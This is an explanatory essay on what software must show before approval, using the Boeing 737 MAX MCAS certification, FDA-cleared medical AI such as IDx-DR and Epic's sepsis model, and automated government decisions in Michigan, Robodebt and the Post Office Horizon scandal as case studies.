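The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before anyone may sell the aircraft in the United States. On paper this is the strictest of the approval routes, but the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every calculation, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to judge compliance on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees work in a unit within the company, and Boeing pays them.

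When the Department of Transportation's inspector general examined this arrangement, about 45 FAA staff were overseeing a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to the unit early in the 737 MAX project, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

The FAA has good reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider could, and the FAA can have its own specialists focus on what is new or dangerous. But the FAA must know which parts those are, and it learns that mostly from Boeing.

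### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres the engine housings produced extra lift, so the pilot did not have to pull the control column as hard as certification rules require. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. MCAS used a sensor that measures the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

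The first design of MCAS worked only at high speed. It activated only when the angle of attack was high and the acceleration was strong, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after finding a similar problem at low speed, Boeing dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could correct this with a switch on the control column, but five seconds later MCAS would do it again.

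Boeing's safety assessment rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rules forbid a design in which one failure can cause a catastrophe, so the rating helped make a single sensor acceptable. The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds, and that if the problem continued they would switch off the motor that moves the tail.

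On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a wrongly calibrated sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew switched off the tail motor, as Boeing and the FAA had advised after the first crash, but at that speed they could not turn the tail back by hand. They switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

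By then the fleet had flown about a million hours. Two crashes in that time is a rate about a thousand or more times the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

#### What the FAA did not know

Boeing had early evidence against its assumption about the pilots. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and called the result catastrophic. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee found that several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this, but found no sign that they had told the agency.

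According to the inspector general, FAA test pilots knew about the 2016 redesign, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft had asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. Most pilots first heard of the system after the Lion Air crash. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions.

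A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities concluded that nobody had presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. The panel believed that FAA engineers would probably have demanded a special review if they had known the details, because MCAS used the tail in a new way. That review would probably have shown that the tail could overpower the pilots.

In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the Boeing 737 MAX fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

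#### Which failures were failures of testing?

MCAS did what its specification required, so it would have passed verification, but its validation was poor. When Boeing tested pilots' reactions in the simulator, it moved the tail as MCAS would but did not simulate the failed sensor. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, pointed out that a real sensor failure also shakes the control column and sets off several speed and altitude warnings. The crews who died had to find the cause amid all of these. Testing ordinary airline pilots in the simulator with a false sensor reading would have cost very little and would probably have shown that four seconds was too optimistic.

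More testing would not have solved the other problems, which were failures of the approval process. The ten-second result already existed, but the people who had it did not pass it on. The FAA let the maker assess much of the risk, received the description of the system in pieces, and approved training without knowing what pilots needed to learn. Relying on a single sensor was a design mistake that both testing and approval should have caught.

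Boeing's defenders are partly right to point to other causes. Indonesian investigators also blamed maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency, and the pilots of an earlier flight on the same Lion Air aircraft had survived the same fault. The NTSB thought the Ethiopian report included too little about its crew's performance. But Boeing's assessment had relied on pilots to rescue the aircraft, so evidence that ordinary pilots might fail to do so also counts against the assessment.

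Few people were held personally responsible for the deaths. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. Prosecutors later revived the case, but a judge dismissed it at their request in November 2025. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot, the only individual charged.

#### The reforms

The new version of MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading, and the pilot can always overpower it with the control column. The FAA grounded the aircraft after the second crash. When it lifted the ban in November 2020, it also required pilots to train in a simulator.

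A law passed the following month requires makers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the aircraft without a command from the pilot. The FAA must now approve each person in the maker's unit who acts on the agency's behalf, and the law makes it illegal for supervisors to interfere with their work. The FAA still delegates work to makers. It took over the final check of every new MAX in 2019. In 2024, an expert panel reported that Boeing's reorganised unit was better protected but that managers still had ways to retaliate against its members. In September 2025, the FAA gave Boeing back part of the final check.

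### Machine learning in aircraft

MCAS was conventional software, so the right engineers could have traced its behaviour to a few written rules if they had seen them. With learned software, the regulator would not have such rules to check.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first detailed proposal for approving machine-learning software in aviation in November 2025. The proposal sorts systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work alongside one, and Level 3 systems act largely on their own. It covers only the first two levels, so it does not yet apply to an airliner that flies itself by machine learning.

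EASA addresses the lack of a specification with *learning assurance*. Developers must define the operating conditions and show that their data represents them. They must keep the test data separate from the training data and give evidence that the model will perform as well on new inputs. They must also check that the model behaves the same after engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer, a problem that Song and colleagues' interviewees had raised about cars.

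Like aviation's existing guidance for software, this gives no failure rate. The argument that the data is representative can also be wrong, much as Boeing's assumption about pilots was. Starting with systems that assist people is risky too, because it relies on a person to notice when the machine is wrong.

### Is approval before sale slower but safer?

Delays in approving self-driving cars seem to depend more on how quickly an authority writes its rules and makes decisions than on whether it decides before sale. Britain had not listed any vehicles eight years after it passed its first law on self-driving cars, while Waymo has carried passengers without a driver in Phoenix since 2020. But China, like Britain, requires permission beforehand, and most of the world's driverless taxis are in China and the United States. CTV News cites a count of 8,000 in the two countries in 2025, more than double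 the year before.

It is harder to tell whether approval is safer. Britain's roads have far fewer deaths per mile than America's, but speeds, distances and drinking also differ, and nearly all cars in both countries have human drivers. Europe has had too few driverless cars to produce a crash record that can be compared with Waymo's.

A better comparison, though a small one, is between California and Arizona. In December 2016 Uber tested self-driving cars in San Francisco and refused to apply for a permit. California cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which didn't require a permit. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian there. The NTSB criticised Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight. But California had given Uber a permit in March 2017, so its permit system might not have prevented the death.

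Waymo's safety record relative to human drivers was better in Phoenix, where the state did not vet the software, than in San Francisco, where two agencies did. The cities differ too much for this to be evidence against permits, but it does suggest that a careful company can be safe without an approving authority. Approval matters most for the makers it stops or forces to improve, and crash statistics don't include cars that never reached the road.

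Airliners are the strongest argument for requiring approval before use. They all need a certificate, and they are extremely safe. They also have trained crews, compulsory maintenance and thorough accident investigations, so certification isn't the only reason for their safety. The FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and other countries' regulators largely relied on its work, so the FAA's mistake put the aircraft into service around the world. EASA did its own examination of the design before letting the MAX fly again. Under the UN's 1958 treaty, cars will spread through a similar reliance on other countries' approvals.

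An outside reviewer can be useful without knowing as much as the maker. A reviewer with a full description of MCAS could have asked what would happen if the one sensor it relied on failed. Such a reviewer must be independent and have access to the whole design, but the FAA had delegated much of its review to Boeing and lacked that access.

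## What must medical software show before it diagnoses patients?

The FAA judged MCAS mainly from what Boeing told it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and much medical software, can demand more direct evidence from a trial in which the software examines patients, and independent specialists check its answers. These trials can be fairly small because the errors they measure are common. The FDA has still authorised most medical AI without such a trial.

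### Three routes to the American market

Most makers use *510(k) clearance*, which requires them to show that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low to moderate risk can take the *De Novo* route, which requires the maker to show that the device itself is safe and effective. High-risk devices need *premarket approval*, the strictest of the three. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* counted 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2024. Of these, 924 came through 510(k) clearance, 22 through De Novo and 4 through premarket approval.

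Clearing a device because it is similar to an earlier one spares makers from repeating a trial for every small variation. But if nobody tested the earlier device on patients, the similarity is little evidence that the new one works, and the new device can then be used to clear the next one.

The latest count comes from Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 (2.5%) to a registered trial. They describe these trials as prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting the data, but their table lists four as retrospective. That leaves 30 devices (2.2%) linked to a prospective trial.

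This is probably an undercount, because the review found trials through links in FDA summaries. It found registered trials for 3 of 1,059 radiology devices, whereas the earlier radiology review, which used the text of the summaries, found prospective testing for 33 of 717. A third review, cited in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, covered 903 devices and found that 8% of the studies were prospective and 2% were randomised. The same article reports that devices authorised without clinical validation are 2.8 times more likely to be recalled, though makers who skip validation may also be less careful in other ways.

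Some software may not need a trial. For example, a program that measures distances on a scan can be tested cheaply on thousands of stored scans. But testing on stored images can make a diagnostic program look better than it is, as happened with the first autonomous diagnostic system.

### The trial behind IDx-DR

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. It decides without a doctor whether a patient has more than a mild form and needs to see a specialist. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 patients with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten American primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training.

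A certified photographer then took a second, more thorough set of images of each patient. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote without seeing the software's answers. IDx, which makes the software, paid for the trial and helped to design it, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and withheld the results from the company until the trial ended.

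The trial measured *sensitivity*, the share of patients with more than mild disease whom the software detects, and *specificity*, the share of patients with mild or no disease whom it correctly clears. IDx had discussed targets of 85% and 82.5% with the FDA in advance. The software achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it in April 2018 through the De Novo route.

The sensitivity estimate is uncertain because only 198 of the 819 patients in the final analysis had the disease. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. To pass its statistical test, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which it did. About half of the patients with the disease had joined through a drive to recruit people with poorly controlled blood sugar. The researchers corrected the specificity for this but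 not the sensitivity, which may be too high if those patients had more obvious disease.

Of the 500 patients recruited without that drive, 97 (19.4%) had the disease. The table applies the trial's accuracy to 1,000 patients at that rate and at 5%, a rate chosen for comparison.

| Per 1,000 patients | 19.4% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients detected | 169 | 44 |
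| Sick patients missed | 25 | 6 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 731 | 862 |
| Healthy patients referred to a specialist | 75 | 88 |
| Share of referred patients who are sick | 69% | 33% |

The software is equally accurate in both columns, but where the disease is rarer, most referrals are unnecessary. A clinic therefore needs to know how common the disease is among its own patients to judge how likely a positive result is to be correct.

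The software misses 25 sick patients in 1,000, but ophthalmologists also miss many. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, so for many patients the alternative to the software is no examination.

An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% in an earlier laboratory test. The experts in that test graded the same images as the software, so they could miss disease that those images didn't show. In the trial, better photographs revealed some disease of this kind. The trial also used pictures taken by newly trained staff, as a clinic would.

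A negative result covers only one disease. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software referred five of them. The other six might have wrongly concluded that their eyes were healthy.

When the maker later paired an updated version with a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new prospective study at eight practices, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. For some changes, makers can instead agree on a plan with the FDA in advance. This maker also accepts contractual liability for the original system in place of the clinician, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

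### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

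Epic's sepsis model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its *area under the curve* (AUC) was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

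Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which patients doctors would recognise as having sepsis, but the patients who most need an alert are those doctors have missed. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the study's finding that the model "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician".

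Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong and the two sides differed over the definition. Amsterdam's "investigation-worthy" label had a similar problem, because it too recorded staff's past decisions.

Results for the first version varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Hospitals treat different patients, bill differently and order tests at different times, so the same score can mean different things at two hospitals.

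Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the first version in all four, but the results still varied:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
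|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer of its sepsis cases. The model did worse at the two specialist centres, Michigan and Oregon, where patients have more complicated conditions and more of them develop sepsis after admission. Sepsis that begins outside the hospital is probably easier to predict.

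The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%, though no model could have given much warning for these patients.

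By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first. Hospitals can adjust the second version to their own patients, so no single trial can establish how well it works at every hospital. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital run its own test.

### From accuracy to patient outcomes

An accurate alert helps a patient only if it leads staff to do something they would not otherwise have done. Researchers can test whether alerts help by randomly choosing which patients or hospitals get the software, then comparing patient outcomes with and without it.

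Few makers have measured whether their software improves patients' outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 34 trials. The main result was accuracy or a similar technical measure in 28 of them, workflow in three, and patient outcomes, such as death or serious illness, in three. The second version of Epic's model has better accuracy figures than the first, but the four-system study was not designed to show whether it saves lives.

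Size is one reason. About 10% of the patients with sepsis in that study died in hospital. Suppose an alert system could lower death rates from *p*<sub>1</sub> = 10% to *p*<sub>2</sub> = 9%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each half of the trial needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

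patients with sepsis, which is about 13,500. The four health systems together had 7,401 cases. Assigning whole hospitals instead of individual patients would usually require even more.

Researchers can run a trial with fewer patients if they measure a step towards better health instead of health itself. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in which autonomous eye screening raised the proportion of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. The trial measured attendance rather than eyesight, but there is good evidence that detecting diabetic retinopathy early protects sight, so more screening probably helps patients.

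That reasoning is weaker for sepsis alerts, because doctors may already be treating the patients the model flags. Alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

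### Which software escapes review

In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation, which is separate from the EU AI Act. The class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software in these classes cannot be sold until an outside organisation called a *notified body* has assessed the maker's evidence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* says that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk but that regulators give too little guidance on how to produce it. In 2025 Prof. Valmed, which answers doctors' questions from a database of guidelines and research, became the first language model approved as a medical device in the EU, in class IIb.

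A 2016 American statute exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information, it must make recommendations to a health professional, and that professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently.

The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. It had previously held that exempt software must offer a choice of options. It now also leaves alone software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one is "clinically appropriate", a term that it does not define, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out. The change has a sensible side, since the old rule could encourage developers to add options that no doctor should choose. FDA's *Clinical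 Decision Support Software* (2026) gives examples of where the line now falls:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules | The FDA still oversees the software |
|---|---|
| Estimating the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicting heart trouble in the next 24 hours |
| Drafting a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Analysing the scan itself |
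| Choosing a course of care for chronic back pain | Choosing care for acute back pain after an injury |

IDx-DR would remain a device because it analyses images. A model like Epic's would too, because the guidance specifically lists sepsis alarm software as a device.

The FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). They found it unusual that the agency had not asked for public comment. A day later, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

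The exemption relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes, much as Boeing relied on pilots. The FDA warns of *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, and says it gets worse when they are in a hurry. For this reason, the agency still oversees software used for urgent decisions. But a doctor who has time may still accept a single, confident recommendation without checking it, and the guidance says only that developers "may need" to test whether users can review the software's reasoning.

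## What must software show before it decides on benefits, jobs or liberty?

The FDA exempts some medical software because a doctor is supposed to check what it recommends. Public agencies in Michigan and Australia removed the officials who used to do this kind of checking. Neither agency had to convince a regulator beforehand that its software worked, and it took years to establish how often each system was wrong.

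### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS, which compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. When the two disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. Claimants then faced penalties of four times the disputed amount, the highest in the country, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds, as Government Technology reported.

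Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records is poor evidence of intent. Some of the mismatches were also false. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week, so wages from one part of a quarter could seem to overlap with a claim from another part. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), this explained some of the fraud findings that the state later reversed. In most of the other reversed cases, claimants had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. Appeal rulings and internal records suggested that the agency had also transferred bad data from its 30-year-old mainframe, but officials would neither confirm nor deny this.

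No check before launch prevented any of this. In late 2016 the agency re-examined 22,427 findings and withdrew 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The full review, which the state published in August 2017, covered every case from October 2013 to August 2015 in which someone had received a fraud penalty and not appealed:

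| Who made the finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | About 70% |

The investigators may have handled a different kind of case, so the table can't show how many mistakes they prevented. But even when an investigator was involved, the review did not uphold 44% of the findings, so adding a person is not enough to make a bad system acceptable.

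Appeals had given the agency little warning because few people filed them. Only 4,955 cases from those years, about 7% of the total, ended in an appeal. If the agency had counted every unappealed finding as correct, it would have put MiDAS's accuracy at more than 92%.

Michigan refunded $20.8 million and now requires a person to verify each fraud finding. In a 2017 settlement, the state's unemployment agency also promised clearer forms and said it would continue to delay collection during appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). In 2022 the state's supreme court allowed claimants to sue for damages, and Michigan settled that case for $20 million.

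### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office had figures only for the whole year. The scheme divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If the average suggested an overpayment, the computer issued a debt notice without human oversight, as The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* describes.

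Suppose, with simplified rates, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The year's income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone who earned that much each fortnight would receive only A$50, so the scheme would demand back A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, even though the worker owes nothing.

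People tend to claim benefits when they are earning least, so a yearly average usually overstates their income for the weeks when they claim. The errors therefore mostly favoured the government. Recipients who disagreed had to find payslips that could be several years old.

Even perfect code would have produced the same debts. The law required evidence of what a person had actually earned in each fortnight, and an average is not evidence of that. Lawyers in the department responsible for social security had said so in 2014, before the launch. Officials left their advice out of the proposal that went to the cabinet, so the people who approved the scheme didn't know it had failed its most important check.

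Tribunals also rejected averaging in individual cases, but the scheme continued, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question for years. When the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, and it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023).

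A royal commission, the most powerful kind of Australian public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called income averaging "patently unreliable" in the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In a sealed chapter, the commission referred several people for possible civil or criminal action, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

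### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Most branches belonged to self-employed postmasters, who had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the postmaster, and obtained hundreds of convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting. It investigated and prosecuted most of these cases itself, even though it was also the supposed victim.

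In one incident, a clerk tried to record an £8,000 cash transfer. The screen froze, the clerk kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The branch then appeared to be £24,000 short.

Testers found errors in the accounting data during acceptance tests in 1999, before the full rollout, but the Post Office accepted the system on condition that the supplier, a subsidiary of Fujitsu, fix them.

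Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have also presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice. Before then, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, on the advice of the Law Commission.

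This presumption speeds up trials by sparing courts a technical inquiry into every record, a benefit Thimbleby acknowledges in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* while criticising the presumption. Most computer records are correct and nobody disputes them. But Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, warns that a presumption causes miscarriages of justice if it is unrealistic to expect anyone to rebut it. A postmaster needed Horizon's error logs to show that the system was at fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled those logs.

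Postmasters lacked the means to challenge Horizon until more than 500 of them sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 the High Court found that errors in the software could have caused the shortfalls, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze). In 2024 Parliament passed a law to overturn about 900 convictions. By 30 September 2026 more than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in redress, according to *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade).

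The presumption is still in force. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in January 2025. In February 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, and in March she proposed a milder version, set out in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The March version would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Courts could have admitted other computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

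She withdrew this amendment too. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the postmasters for years, had met the minister and believed that she preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. He was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but complained that this would leave "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable".

He may be right about the limits of that route. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 20th March, 2026* (2026) and *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence. At the June meeting, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, as is the presumption. New rules could give defendants better opportunities to challenge a computer record, but courts would probably still start by presuming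 it correct.

Other countries ask for more. Citing a letter from the minister, Arbuthnot told the Lords that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. US Courts (2025) reports that a committee in the United States has proposed that machine output offered without an expert witness meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

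Section 69 might not have prevented the postmasters' convictions even if it had still been in force. It required evidence that the computer was working, and Fujitsu employees testified in several trials that Horizon was. A list of Horizon's known errors would have helped the defence more than another assurance from the supplier.

### What a test before launch would have caught

These failures had four kinds of cause, and a single system could suffer from several of them.

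| Cause | Example | Would a test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | Horizon recorded one transfer four times | Frequent errors, yes; rare ones, probably not |
| Wrong rule, correctly coded | Robodebt used average income as actual income | Only if testers compared the results with real earnings |
| Bad input data | Michigan matched quarterly wages to weekly claims | Yes, if testers used real records |
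| No human check | Michigan treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud | Only if the test included the whole procedure |

Robodebt would have passed verification but failed validation. Before the scheme, staff investigated overpayments by asking employers for pay records, so the government already had cases in which it knew what people had actually earned. It could have run the averaging formula on these cases and counted how many of the resulting debts were wrong.

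In a basic test of any such system, testers would first run the software on past cases that had been settled on full evidence. They would count wrong accusations and missed overpayments separately, and compare the rates between groups. They should compare people by sex and nationality, and also look at groups the rule is likely to treat badly, such as people with irregular earnings or those who have moved house. They would then send a random sample of new cases to reviewers from outside the agency who had not seen the software's answers. The sample has to include cases the software did not flag so that the reviewers can find what it missed.

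The reviewers need at most about 385 files (1.96<sup>2</sup> × 0.25 / 0.05<sup>2</sup>) to estimate an error rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. At 20 minutes per file, that takes about 128 hours. Separate estimates for five groups would require at most about 1,925 files, far fewer than the 62,784 cases Michigan later had to review. That would take one person about 640 hours, or roughly four months.

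It takes far fewer tests to show that a system is very bad than to show that it is good. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 correct decisions in a row. But if 85% of a system's fraud findings are wrong, a random sample of ten has a 99.9% chance of including at least five mistakes. A single caseworker checking such a sample could have discovered Michigan's problem in an afternoon.

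A trial at a few hundred branches is unlikely to reveal Horizon's rarer faults, such as one that appears a few times a year across thousands of branches. The Post Office could have found such faults by treating postmasters' complaints as evidence about the software. Testing also can't settle whether a rule is lawful. A lawyer has to assess that, and Robodebt shows that someone also has to act on the lawyer's answer.

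### What the rules now require

Canada has one of the oldest sets of rules, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. A federal agency must complete a questionnaire about each system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels, from Level I for decisions with brief, reversible effects to Level IV for those with permanent effects. Before launch, the agency must test the data for unintended bias. At Level II and above, it must also obtain a peer review, which can come from a government expert, an academic or a paid contractor. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

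The agency fills in the questionnaire itself, and its answers about safeguards can lower the system's level. A system that scores 58% of the maximum for risk is at Level III, which begins just above 50%. If the agency scores at least 80% on the questions about safeguards, it may deduct 15% of the risk score, bringing the score down to about 49%. The system is then at Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Rewarding safeguards is sensible, but this deduction can remove the requirement for the most important one.

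The directive also requires agencies to consult their lawyers when they first plan a system. That is a good rule, but it is not enough by itself, since Australian officials had consulted their lawyers too.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memo M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" uses of AI by US federal agencies. A use is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. The agency must test the system in advance under conditions that reflect its real use. It must also write an impact assessment, have someone who did not build the system review it, and offer people a way to appeal. If the supplier won't share the code, the agency can test the system by feeding it cases and examining the answers.

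An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. Since April 2026, agencies have had to stop using high-impact systems that neither comply nor have a waiver. But each agency judges its own compliance, so a list of compliant systems is weak evidence that the tests were adequate. The memo doesn't bind state governments, so it would not have applied to Michigan.

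The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it helps decide who receives public benefits or who gets a job. Many uses in policing, migration and the courts are also high-risk. Developers must test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds before sale, but the Act lets them choose the thresholds. For example, a company could allow 10% of benefit refusals to be wrong if it could defend that figure as appropriate.

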